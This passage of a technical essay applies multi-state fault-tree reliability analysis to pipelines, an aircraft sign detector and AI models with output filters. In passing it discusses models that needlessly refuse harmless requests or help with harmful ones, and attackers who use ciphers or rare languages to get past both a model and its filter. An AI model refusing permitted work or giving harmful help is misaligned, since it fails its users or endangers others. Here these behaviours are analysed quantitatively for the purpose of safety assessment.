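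Both limits are still exponential, and listing the states is easier for a system with 81 joint states. Exact reliability calculation is also "#P-hard", meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast for all such problems. When an exact answer would take too long to compute, stopping the algebraic sum early still gives upper and lower bounds.

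Approximate methods can handle much larger systems than exact ones. Byun, Ryu and Song (2026), in *Reference-state System Reliability method for scalable uncertainty quantification of coherent systems*, draw random combinations of component states and compare them with known boundary points. In a monotone system, a combination at least as good as a known success is also a success, and one at least as bad as a known failure is also a failure. If these comparisons don't classify a combination, the program evaluates the structure function and then changes one component at a time until it finds a new boundary point.

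One test of the new method examined whether two given nodes stay connected in a network with 119 nodes and 295 links that could fail. An earlier method ran for 12 days, reached its memory limit and left 0.2% of the probability unclassified. The new method left less than 0.001% unclassified in under four minutes. It made less progress on the harder question of whether the whole network stays connected. After nearly five hours on two graphics processors, it had found more than 560,000 boundary points, but 0.2% was still unclassified. The program can evaluate the remaining samples one by one, which is slower but doesn't make the answer wrong.

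Extra system states also require more computation. Byun and colleagues distinguished three levels of connection in a smaller network. The boundary between the lowest level and the other two required 8,680 points, and the boundary below the top level required another 10,624.

### A probability for every state

None of these methods reduces the number of probabilities that someone has to supply, and better algorithms cannot either, because the probabilities are inputs. The algebraic formulas of 2026, for example, take as given the probability that each component is at each level or better. A binary component needs one probability, a three-state component two and a five-state component four. Twenty three-state components therefore need 40 estimates, which is twice as many as twenty binary components need but far fewer than the 3.5 billion joint states.

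The extra estimates can greatly affect the results. The strict binary tree requires only the filter's total probability of falling short, 0.20, while the three-state version also requires the split between state 1 (0.15) and state 0 (0.05). If the split were actually 0.10 and 0.10, the system would still fall short of state 2 with probability 0.02, but the probability of a fully harmful answer would double to 0.002. The probability of the most serious result depends on the rarest states, for which tests provide the fewest examples. Liu and colleagues report that representative data for multi-state systems are hard to obtain even in engineering.

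Independence reduces the number of probabilities that must be estimated. The model and the filter need four if they are independent and eight if they are not, because each of the nine pairs of states then has its own probability, and the ninth follows from the other eight since all nine sum to one. For ten three-state components, dependence raises the number from 20 to as many as 59,048. Sampling methods can handle dependent components, but only if someone can first specify how the components' failures depend on each other.

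## Failures that cannot be ranked on one scale

Giving every state a number puts all the states in order, but some pairs of failures can't be ordered because neither is a milder form of the other. For example, a safety valve on a pipeline can close when nothing is wrong, which halts production, or stay open when the pressure is dangerously high, which can cause a disaster.

Rauzy and Yang (2019), in *Decision Diagram Algorithms to Extract Minimal Cutsets of Finite Degradation Models*, replace the numbered scale with a "finite degradation structure". It consists of:

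- a finite set of states
- a partial order, which ranks some pairs of states by how degraded they are and may leave other pairs unranked
- one state, normally "working", that is less degraded than all the others

The chain of working, degraded and failed meets this definition, and it happens to rank every pair of states. Another three-state structure has working, failed safe and failed dangerous. Both failures are worse than working, but the order doesn't rank them against each other.

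Unranked pairs also appear when an analyst combines components. One joint state is worse than another only if at least one component is worse and none is better. With two pumps, the state where only the first is degraded and the state where only the second is degraded are therefore unranked, even though each pump's own states form a simple chain.

### A pipeline protection system

Rauzy and Yang take their example from a technical report of the International Organization for Standardization. Three sensors, two logic solvers (small control computers) and two valves protect a section of pipe from overpressure, and closing either valve is enough to protect it. Sensor 1 reports to logic solver 1, which can close valve 1. Sensors 2 and 3 report to logic solver 2, which can close both valves and acts if either sensor detects overpressure.

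The model has four states:

- W: working
- S: failed safe (it closes the valves, or helps to, for no reason)
- D: failed dangerous, and someone has detected it
- U: failed dangerous, and nobody has detected it

U is worse than D, and D is worse than W. S is worse than W but unranked against D and U.

An analyst could draw a separate fault tree for each kind of failure, which Rauzy and Yang call tedious and error-prone. They keep a single tree and turn its gates into tables. The series gate, which replaces OR, combines the state of everything upstream (rows) with that of the next component (columns):

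| Series | W | S | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | W | S | D | U |
| **S** | S | S | D | D |
| **D** | D | S | D | D |
| **U** | U | S | D | U |

The component further downstream has priority. If that component works, it passes on whatever it receives, and if it has failed safe, the valve closes regardless of the sensors. An undetected failure counts as detected if a component upstream has already failed in a way that people notice.

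The parallel gate, which replaces AND, combines two branches that can each protect the pipe:

| Parallel | W | S | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | W | S | W | W |
| **S** | S | S | S | S |
| **D** | W | S | D | U |
| **U** | W | S | U | U |

One working branch makes up for a dangerous failure in the other, but a false alarm in either branch stops production.

To find minimal cut sets, the analyst first chooses an outcome, such as "failed dangerous", which covers D and U. The outcome must include every state worse than any it contains, so D alone would not qualify because U is worse. A cut set is an assignment of failed states to some components that produces the outcome while the rest are working. It is minimal if no less degraded assignment produces the same outcome. For example, the system fails undetected if sensor 2 is in D and both sensor 3 and valve 1 are in U, but this cut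 set is not minimal because the system also fails undetected when sensor 3 is only in D. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Finite Degradation Structures* (2020), adds a counterpart to minimal path sets, consisting of the most degraded states in which the system still performs.

The seven components have 5,184 joint states, and a decision diagram of 147 nodes covers them all. With independent components and maintenance once a year, the results were:

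| Outcome | Minimal cut sets | Probability after six months | Probability after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed safe | 5 | 0.0631 | 0.121 |
| Failed dangerous, detected or not | 7 | 0.000243 | 0.000957 |
| Failed dangerous, undetected | 12 | 0.0000385 | 0.000146 |

Any sensor or logic solver can cause a needless shutdown by itself, whereas every dangerous failure takes at least two components, most often the two valves. If a binary tree had "the system fails" as its top event, needless shutdowns would make up more than 99% of the probability, and the rare disasters would hardly affect the result. (The article's list of failure rates gives the logic solvers a tenth of the safe failure rate that these results imply. The listed rate would lower the yearly figure for needless shutdowns to about 0.08, which is still far above the dangerous ones.)

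Adding up the cut sets' probabilities can give too low a result here, though it never does in an ordinary tree. The seven probabilities that Rauzy and Yang list for dangerous failure after a year add up to 0.00080, 16% below the exact figure. Each one covers components only when they are in state D, not when they are in U, so an analyst who wants a total has to count "D or worse".

### Refusing too much and helping too much

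An AI assistant fails safe when it refuses a harmless request, and fails dangerously when it helps with a harmful one. A "safe" failure can still do harm, as when the assistant refuses to explain what to do about an overdose. A partial order doesn't require ranking the refusal as the less severe failure.

The parallel gate fits the AI model and its output filter. Harm still has a single minimal cut set, in which both fail dangerously. Needless refusal has two minimal cut sets of one failure each, because a refusal by either the model or the filter leaves the user without an answer. With a second filter, harm would require three failures instead of two, but there would also be a third way to refuse needlessly.

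The scale from 0 to 2 in the running example does not show this trade-off, because the example starts with a harmful request. A filter that blocked every answer would always be in state 2, and the probability of a fully harmful answer would drop from 0.001 to 0, but the assistant would be unusable.

Real models differ in this way. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two defended models that were equally resistant to attacks, so a score for resistance alone would rank them as equals. But one refused almost all of 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look toxic, while the other refused about as often as the undefended model.

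A valve cannot be stuck open and closed at once, but a model can have both faults, on different requests. Its state is then a pair of grades, one for each fault, and one model is worse than another only if it is worse on one grade and no better on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). Five of the models, all small and several generations old, had these rates on one benchmark:

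| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Complies with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

In five of the ten possible pairs, one model has lower rates of both needless refusal and harmful compliance. Qwen is better than Llama on both, for example, but Qwen and Falcon are each better on one. To rank all five models, someone has to decide how many percentage points of needless refusal are as bad as one point of harmful compliance. DeepSeek ranks above Airavata if that number is 2 and below it if the number is 3. Falcon ranks above Qwen only if the number is above 54.

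That weight also has to reflect how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of traffic, only someone who considers a harmful answer about 5,400 times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer Falcon. Any single score implies such a judgement, whether or not anyone made it deliberately. The measurements are also uncertain, because Al Hasan and Biswas used AI models to classify the answers, and two such models agreed closely about refusals but much less about harmful compliance.

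### When a better part makes a worse system

Rauzy and Yang remark that partial orders often break the rule that improving a component never makes the system worse. In their example, all three pipeline sensors have failed dangerously and undetected, so the system is in U. If logic solver 1 then fails safe, it closes a valve and the system moves to S. The components are now in a worse state, but the system is not, because neither S nor U is ranked above the other.

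The tables also imply that a second failure can keep the pipeline running. A false alarm from sensor 1 shuts the pipeline down. If valve 1 is also stuck open, the false alarm has no effect and valve 2 still protects the pipe, so the system is in state W. Repairing valve 1 during the false alarm would stop production.

A more capable AI model may give more dangerous help. Suppose a stronger model replaces the one in the running example and still gives fully harmful answers 2% of the time. The overall probability of a fully harmful answer stays at 0.001, but each such answer may be more useful to an attacker. This breaks monotonicity if the analyst ranks models by capability, but not if she ranks them by the harm their answers can do.

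The evidence here is thin. Al Hasan and Biswas found no rise in harmful compliance across several generations of Llama and Qwen models. But the prompts concerned hate speech, for which technical skill hardly matters, and the study measured how often the models complied, not how useful their help was.

Another worry is that a better automatic check makes human reviewers less attentive. In the strict version of the running example, the system falls short with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. If a person does the filtering and a new model cuts the first factor to 0.05, the probability should fall to 0.01. But if the reviewer comes to trust the model and misses problems 40% of the time instead of 20%, the probability returns to 0.02, and any further loss of attention makes it higher than it was with the old model.

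In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of differing quality on job applications, and those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and points the same way, though less directly. In that study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed a defect when it made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described the mechanism: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

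The experiment did not vary the quality of the checks, and a defect that triggers no alarm is harder to find anyway. The results therefore support the claim that people rely on a passed check, but not the stronger claim that a better check leaves them worse off overall. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives the stronger claim from a mathematical model in which a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, depending on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two. In the paper's own experiment, however, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

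In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the team generally did better than either the person or the AI alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, and argues that even a mediocre AI helps if its errors are only weakly correlated with people's. These results compare AI help with no AI help, so they are good reasons to add a check. They don't show whether improving the check further would help, since the reviewer's error rate could change as the check improves.

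### Calculations that need monotonicity

A better check can make reviewers less attentive, but the structure function still holds because, in any given state of attention, a better check either helps or makes no difference. The check changes the probability of each state of attention, so the cut sets remain valid and the only error is in multiplying the probabilities. Analysts can correct this by measuring how often reviewers miss a problem with each version of the check in place, instead of reusing the old figure.

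A function that is not monotone causes further problems. Caltais and colleagues note that in an ordinary tree, a cut set remains a cut set when more failures occur. For the pipeline's false alarm, a cut set can stop being one once valve 1 is stuck. An accurate list of the combinations that cause the false alarm must therefore include working parts as well as failed ones, which requires adding NOT gates to the tree. The smallest such combinations are called prime implicants.

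Engineers have long disagreed about whether non-coherent modelling is worth the effort. According to Sharvia and Papadopoulos (2008), in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*, opponents consider a system badly designed if it benefits from failures. They also argue that a part works with a probability close to 1, so leaving out the condition that it works hardly changes the result. That holds for reliable valves, but the filter in the running example performs fully only 80% of the time, so leaving out that condition would overstate the term's probability by a quarter.

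Sharvia and Papadopoulos also point out that the condition can suggest a remedy. If oil leaks when a pipe is damaged AND the oil supply has NOT failed, shutting off the supply stops the leak. A tree that contains only the damaged pipe does not show this option.

Suppose human reviewers read every answer when an automatic check is down (A), but only the answers it flags when it is up. If it is down, harm gets through when there are too few reviewers to read everything (B). If it is up, harm gets through when the answer is of a kind that the check misses (C):

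harm = (A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C)

If B and C are both true, harm gets through whether the check is up or down. "B AND C" is therefore a third prime implicant, which some algorithms miss. Sharvia and Papadopoulos find these missed combinations with the consensus law, which adds "B AND C" to any expression of this form.

Rankings of components by importance fail too. A common measure, due to Birnbaum, is the probability that a component's failure makes the difference between a working system and a failed one. Analysts usually calculate it as the system's failure probability when the component has failed, minus the system's failure probability when the component works. Here the difference is P(B) − P(C), if the events are independent. If both probabilities are 0.1, the check's calculated importance is zero, even though the check can affect whether the system fails.

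Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, measure the effects of failure and repair separately. The check's failure causes harm if B is true and C is not, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Its repair causes harm if C is true and B is not, which also has probability 0.09. The check's total importance is the sum, 0.18.

Several shortcuts also rely on monotonicity and can give wrong answers if improving a part can harm the whole. They include the sampling method of Byun and colleagues and the usual calculation for fuzzy fault trees, which finds the ends of a range by setting every input to its lowest or highest value. Another is a method Rauzy and Yang use to shrink large decision diagrams, which cuts off unlikely branches and treats them as if the system were working. They fix this by marking those branches as unknown. Counting all of them as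 not producing the outcome gives a lower bound on its probability, and counting all of them as producing it gives an upper bound.

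## Turning a learned component's errors into failure states

Each of a component's states needs a probability. Identical valves corrode and stick at different times, so a valve's failure probability is the fraction that have stuck by a given date. A trained model doesn't wear out. Once training has ended, an image detector is a fixed calculation, so if it misses a sign in one photograph, it will miss the sign in that photograph every time.

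### A frequency over inputs

Conventional software has the same property, and for that reason among others, aviation guidelines set failure probabilities only for hardware. For software they prescribe how rigorously developers must work. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a learned component can have a failure probability all the same, because its inputs vary even though it does not:

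P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × [1 if the output for x is wrong, otherwise 0]

Here P(x) is how often input x occurs in use. Machine-learning researchers call the failure probability the generalisation error, and they estimate it by running the model on data it did not see in training. The estimate is good only if those data resemble the inputs in use. For example, a detector that misses every sign in low sun and none otherwise fails with probability 0.1 at an airport where a tenth of the images have low sun, and 0.01 where a hundredth do.

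A detector's state describes how it handles one input and may be different a minute later, whereas a stuck valve stays stuck until someone repairs it. A second copy of the same detector also adds no protection, because both copies miss exactly the same images, whereas two identical valves rarely stick on the same day.

Language models add an element of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random. The 1 or 0 in the formula then becomes a fraction, the share of attempts at input x that go wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. A model that always fails on a tenth of its questions has the same failure probability as one that fails a tenth of the time on every question. Asking again helps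 only with the second model, and asking each question only once does not reveal which kind of failure a model has.

### A warning system for taxiing aircraft

Pai's example is a camera system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A neural network checks each image for a sign, a simple rule determines whether enough images contain one, and if so, the system warns the pilots. Because the pilots are also looking out of the window, a malfunction counts as minor, and civil aviation rules allow a minor malfunction once in 1,000 flight hours.

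A fault tree divides that allowance between hardware faults and sign-detection failures. The share for sign detection is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves it, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two such signs. The target is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The detector sees 12 images of each sign, and the rule requires at least 6 detections, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the detector misses it in 7 or more images. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image, and assume that the images are independent. Any particular sequence with i misses has probability pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, and there are C(12, i) such sequences, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Adding up the cases from 7 to 12 gives the binomial formula:

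P(sign missed) = sum for i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

With p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. So a detector that misses one image in ten would miss only one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the target rate. The total reaches the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and the maximum true miss rate at 0.124.

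The gap between those two figures determines how much testing the detector needs. Pai allows the measured rate to differ from the true one by half the gap, ε = 0.012, and accepts a probability of δ = 0.001 that the difference is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, then gives the number of test images:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393

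These images have to be independent, so a few long videos would not be enough. As Pai points out, the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. The usual normal approximation would require about 6,800 images at a miss rate of 0.1.

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the detector's misses are independent from image to image. At the assumed taxi speed of 30 knots, the 12 images span little more than a second and show almost the same scene. Pai concedes that the misses are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify these, including the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, with real image sequences. Testing the target directly would expose a detector whose misses cluster. But Pai also writes that the requirements meet the target "by construction", which is true only if misses are independent. If the detector missed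 either all 12 images of a sign or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

The study also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. This omission matters most for the rule of 6 detections, because lowering that number has no drawback if false alarms are ignored. If one detection in 12 were enough, a detector that missed 49% of all images would meet the target, but any shadow it mistook for a sign would set off the alert.

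### The cut between hit and miss

An image detector returns a box, a label and usually a confidence score, each of which can be slightly or badly wrong. The fault tree doesn't include these degrees of error, because Pai counts an output as a hit if the sign has the correct label and a correct box, and as a miss otherwise. A box that is slightly too wide therefore affects the calculation in the same way as a missing box.

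The position of that cut has a large effect because the detector must miss seven times for the system to miss a sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector finds nothing in 8% of images and draws a misplaced box in another 4%. If misplaced boxes count as misses, p is 0.12 and the system misses a sign with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. If they count as hits, p is 0.08 and the probability falls by a factor of 14, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

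The second figure is arguably the right one for this alert, because the pilots need to know that there is a sign ahead, and a misplaced box still alerts them to it. If the system used the box to estimate the distance to the sign, the first figure would be safer.

### Boundaries that follow from the system

The same question, what the rest of the system does with the output, can replace hit and miss with three states. In the braking example, a late alert is worse than an early one, and Pai's figures show how late is too late. At 30 knots the aircraft covers 15.43 metres per second. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 6 m/s². The distance needed to stop is:

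15.43 × 3 + 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 46.3 + 19.8 = 66.1 m

An automatic brake with no reaction time would need only the 19.8 m. The real system has such a brake, although Pai's analysis covers only the alert. The three states could therefore be:

- State 2: the alert comes at least 66 m before the sign, so the pilot can stop in time.
- State 1: it comes between 66 m and 20 m before the sign, so only the automatic brake can stop the aircraft in time.
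- State 0: it comes later or not at all, and the aircraft passes the sign.

Each boundary marks a point at which a different part of the system has to prevent the accident. To see what moving one does, take 1,000 invented test approaches, with failure rates far above the target so that the numbers are easy to read:

| Distance to the sign when the alert comes | Approaches |
|---|---|
| 66 m or more | 940 |
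| 50 to 66 m | 30 |
| 46 to 50 m | 5 |
| 40 to 46 m | 5 |
| 20 to 40 m | 10 |
| under 20 m, or no alert | 10 |

The same 1,000 approaches give very different state probabilities under different boundaries:

| Boundaries | Reason | State 2 | State 1 | State 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 m and 20 m | stopping distances on a dry surface | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50 m and 20 m | 50 is a round number | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
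| 66 m and 46 m | no automatic brake | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 86 m and 40 m | wet surface that halves the braking | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The round number makes the detector look better because it counts as full performance 30 approaches in which the pilot could not have stopped. In an aircraft without an automatic brake, a pilot who gets the alert at 46 m or less reaches the sign before starting to brake, so the lower boundary moves up and state 0 becomes two and a half times as likely. On the wet surface, the pilot needs 86 m, but Pai's system only has to detect signs from 85 m. Even a perfect detector could not deliver an alert in time, and a score for the detector alone would not show this.

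One of Pai's own requirements has a boundary of the other kind, based on what is statistically usual rather than on any effect on the aircraft. It limits the share of missed images in any run of 12 to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses exceed that limit, although the alert still works with six. A detector that meets the requirement of p = 0.1 would exceed the limit in 11% of runs, even if its misses were independent.

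The same approach works for the output filter in the running example. The boundaries between its states have to depend on what a user could do with the remaining text, which is harder to measure than a word count. The percentage of harmful text removed is a natural score, but boundaries at, say, 95% and 50% would put some cases in the wrong state. If the filter deletes 95% of an answer but leaves the one step that the user was missing, it has let the harm through, and the case belongs in state 0. A filter that deletes only that step may score 5% and still belong in state 2.

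If two states have the same effect on everything else in the tree, the analyst can merge them and have one fewer probability to estimate. The analyst should also fix the boundaries before running the tests, because anyone who can move them afterwards can choose the state probabilities. Even a well-placed boundary puts nearly identical events, such as alerts at 65 m and 67 m, in different states. Fuzzy states are meant to make that transition more gradual.

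### Right, declined or wrong

A language model can answer a factual question correctly, decline to answer, or answer wrongly, and these three states are easy to observe. If the model declines, the user or the surrounding software can look the answer up, but a wrong answer looks like a right one and prompts no such check. This is a good reason to number a correct answer 2, declining 1 and a wrong answer 0. When there is no time to look anything up, declining may be as bad as answering wrongly, and the two could share a state.

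The best-known current figures for this come from a firm that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% in November 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had one of 55%, both at their highest effort setting. This does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers were false. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced the test, define the rate as:

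rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Right answers are missing from the denominator. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, so it is a conditional probability. A fault tree needs the share of all questions, which also depends on accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right:

P(wrong) = rate × (1 − accuracy)

If Astra's accuracy were 50%, it would have answered about 30% of all questions wrongly, and if it were 70%, about 18%. For some older models, Jackson and colleagues give both figures, from which the shares follow:

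| Model (2025) | Published rate | Right | Declined or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 81% | 39% | 12% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 16% | 62% | 22% |

A binary tree would again need a cut-off. If anything short of a right answer counts as a failure, Haiku is the worst of the three, with a failure probability of 0.84 against 0.61 for the others. If only a wrong answer counts, Haiku is the best by a wide margin. The first cut-off also cannot distinguish GPT-5 from Grok 4. In a starker case from *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but one gave false answers to 30.0% of all questions and the other to 58.7%.

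The published rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, declines 30 and gets 30 wrong, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 60 right, declines 10 and still gets 30 wrong, which raises the rate to 75%.

Each of these shares is a frequency over the test's own questions, not the probability that an ordinary user gets a false answer. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and filtered them to be hard for leading models. They also told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, an instruction most users don't give.

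The middle state is not always harmless either. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, then checked 64 answers in which the model had declined. In 17% of them, the model went on to make false statements about something related. An analyst who puts every declined answer in state 1 would overlook these false statements.

### How many tests a rare state needs

A rare state may not turn up in testing. If a failure has probability p, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show at that confidence that the braking system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, engineers would need about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a miss.

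In the running example, a fully harmful answer reaches the user with probability 0.001. Showing directly that the rate is no higher would take 3,000 harmful requests without a failure. If the model and the filter fail independently, testing them separately would take only about 210 tests. About 150 tests without a failure would bound the model's rate of complete failure at 0.02, 60 would bound the filter's at 0.05, and the product of the two bounds is 0.001. Separate tests can't show that the failures are independent, so the analyst needs some other reason to believe it.

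A few observed failures give only a rough estimate of how likely a failure state is. Of the 1,000 invented approaches, 10 ended in state 0. The 95% confidence interval for that state's probability runs from about 0.005 to 0.018, so its upper end is nearly four times its lower end, while the probability of state 2 is known to within about 0.015 either way. Splitting a failure into more states leaves fewer cases in each and widens the intervals further.

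### Graders and partial failures

Someone also has to decide which state each output belongs to, and the middle states are the hardest to judge. The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues used have four classes, including one for partly right answers. Another grader could reasonably reverse these three decisions from the instructions. If the reference answer is 100 million, "100.2 million" counts as correct. If it is 28 million, "28.1 million" counts as only partly right, because it has more detail than the question asked for. A software version given as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" counts as wrong, although the explanation beside it describes the answer as correct but incomplete.

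An AI model applied these rules. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades were closer to human graders' than those of three other models, but they do not give a rate of agreement. In Al Hasan and Biswas's refusal study, the two AI classifiers agreed less about harmful compliance than about refusals, probably because a refusal is usually explicit, while harmful compliance is a matter of degree. The estimates are therefore least reliable for harmful compliance, which is the outcome of greatest concern.

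When a state is rare, most of the cases reported by even a good grader can be false. Suppose fully harmful answers occur once in 1,000 requests, and the grader catches them all but also mistakes 0.5% of the other answers for fully harmful ones. The measured rate is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.005, or about 0.006, which is six times the true rate. Checking every reported case by hand would remove most of the error, and it would not take long because there are few cases. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three AI judges in some of its other tests to reduce bias towards models from the judge's own family. A majority vote corrects an error made by one judge, but not an error that all three make.

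### Estimates that expire

Unlike a valve's failure rate, which applies to other valves of the same type, a model's failure rate applies only to that model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. Keeping the old numbers in a fault tree after switching models would have overstated the probability of a wrong answer by a factor of about two. An unnoticed rise in the error rate would be more dangerous, because the tree would then understate that probability.

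GPT-6.2 Astra followed ten weeks later with an apparently worse rate of 59%, but we can't tell from the two rates whether the newer model guesses more. During those ten weeks, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the test by removing questions that had become too easy or were public, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones. In terms of Pai's formula, both the model and the frequencies P(x) had changed. A valid comparison would require running both models on the same questions.

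Inputs can also drift while the model stays the same. Pai treats the miss rate as constant only while the mix of images is stable, and advises engineers to state how long they expect it to stay stable. If an airport repaints its signs, for example, the old estimate of the detector's miss rate could become wrong.

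## How inputs and setting change the chance of failure

A component's operating context is the kinds of input it receives, the conditions it works in, and how often each occurs. Even when the mix of inputs is stable, a single failure rate averages over easy and hard conditions. This averaging is harmless when the top event depends on one output, but it can give a badly wrong probability when several outputs have to fail together, as they do under an AND gate or a rule that counts detections.

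### A detector in fog

Pai's airport system overlooks a No Entry sign if its detector misses the sign in at least 7 of 12 images, and the detector may miss at most 0.1 of images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it misses 0.05 of images in clear weather, which prevails 90% of the time, and 0.55 in fog, which accounts for the other 10%. The average meets the requirement exactly:

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.045 + 0.055 = 0.1

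With this average, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ that the system misses a sign. Applying the formula to each kind of weather first and averaging afterwards gives a very different answer:

| Weather | Share of signs | Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0.00000045 |
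| Fog | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.527 | 0.0527 |

The total is about 0.053, or one sign in 19 instead of one in 20,000. That is more than 260 times the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The detector misses an average of 0.6 of the 12 images in clear weather, so it almost never misses seven or more. In fog the average rises to 6.6, and seven or more misses are more likely than not.

The 12 images come so close together that either all of them are foggy or none are, so the average gives the wrong answer. It would give the right one if fog came and went at random from one image to the next.

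The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. A detector that never missed a sign in clear weather would have an average miss rate of only 0.055, but the system would still overlook 5.3% of signs. To meet the target, engineers would have to cut the miss rate in fog to just under 0.18.

Pai defends the independence assumption by pointing out that the formula only sets requirements, and by arguing that random misses lie between a perfect detector and one that always fails. Pai concludes that any detector verified against the requirements will also meet the target. This is true if engineers verify the requirement for whole signs, which is the target itself, but not if they verify only the requirement for single images. The detector in this example meets the single-image requirement and still misses the target.

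Pai's test of 26,393 independent images would not expose the problem, because images from unrelated moments measure the average well but can't show whether misses cluster. Sequences of images from the same approach can show this. In 200 approaches in mixed weather, engineers should see about ten missed signs, compared with the 0.01 they would expect if misses were independent, so they would notice that something was wrong even if nobody had thought of fog.

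Such sequence tests matter more because fog also makes it harder for the pilots, the main safeguard, to see the signs themselves.

### A model and a filter with the same weak spot

The AI model and its output filter can share a weakness in the same way. Suppose that 5% of the harmful requests use odd phrasing, such as a rare language or a cipher, and that the two components fail independently within each kind of request:

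| Requests | Share | Model fails completely | Filter fails completely | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly phrased | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.0903 |
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Average | | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0048 |

The averages for the model and the filter are unchanged, and multiplying them again gives 0.001. The true figure is almost five times higher, and 94% of it comes from the oddly phrased requests.

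For two contexts, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let w be the share of oddly phrased requests, p₁ and p₂ the model's failure probabilities in the odd and ordinary contexts, and q₁ and q₂ the filter's:

P(both fail) = average p × average q + w × (1 − w) × (p₁ − p₂) × (q₁ − q₂)

Here that is 0.001 + 0.0475 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.001 + 0.0038 = 0.0048. The second term, the covariance, is positive if both components fail more often in the same context, negative if they fail more often in different contexts, and zero if either has the same failure rate in every context.

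A filter with a higher average failure rate can therefore make the system safer. If a different filter failed completely on 10% of requests of both kinds, its average failure rate would be twice the current filter's, but the probability of both components failing together would be 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, less than half the current probability. Someone choosing a filter should check whether it tends to fail on the same requests as the model before comparing average scores.

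### Attackers choose the context

The weather takes no notice of the detector, whereas people who want harmful answers look for requests that work. With the failure rates above, the probability that both components fail depends on w as follows:

P(both fail) = 0.0003 + 0.09 × w

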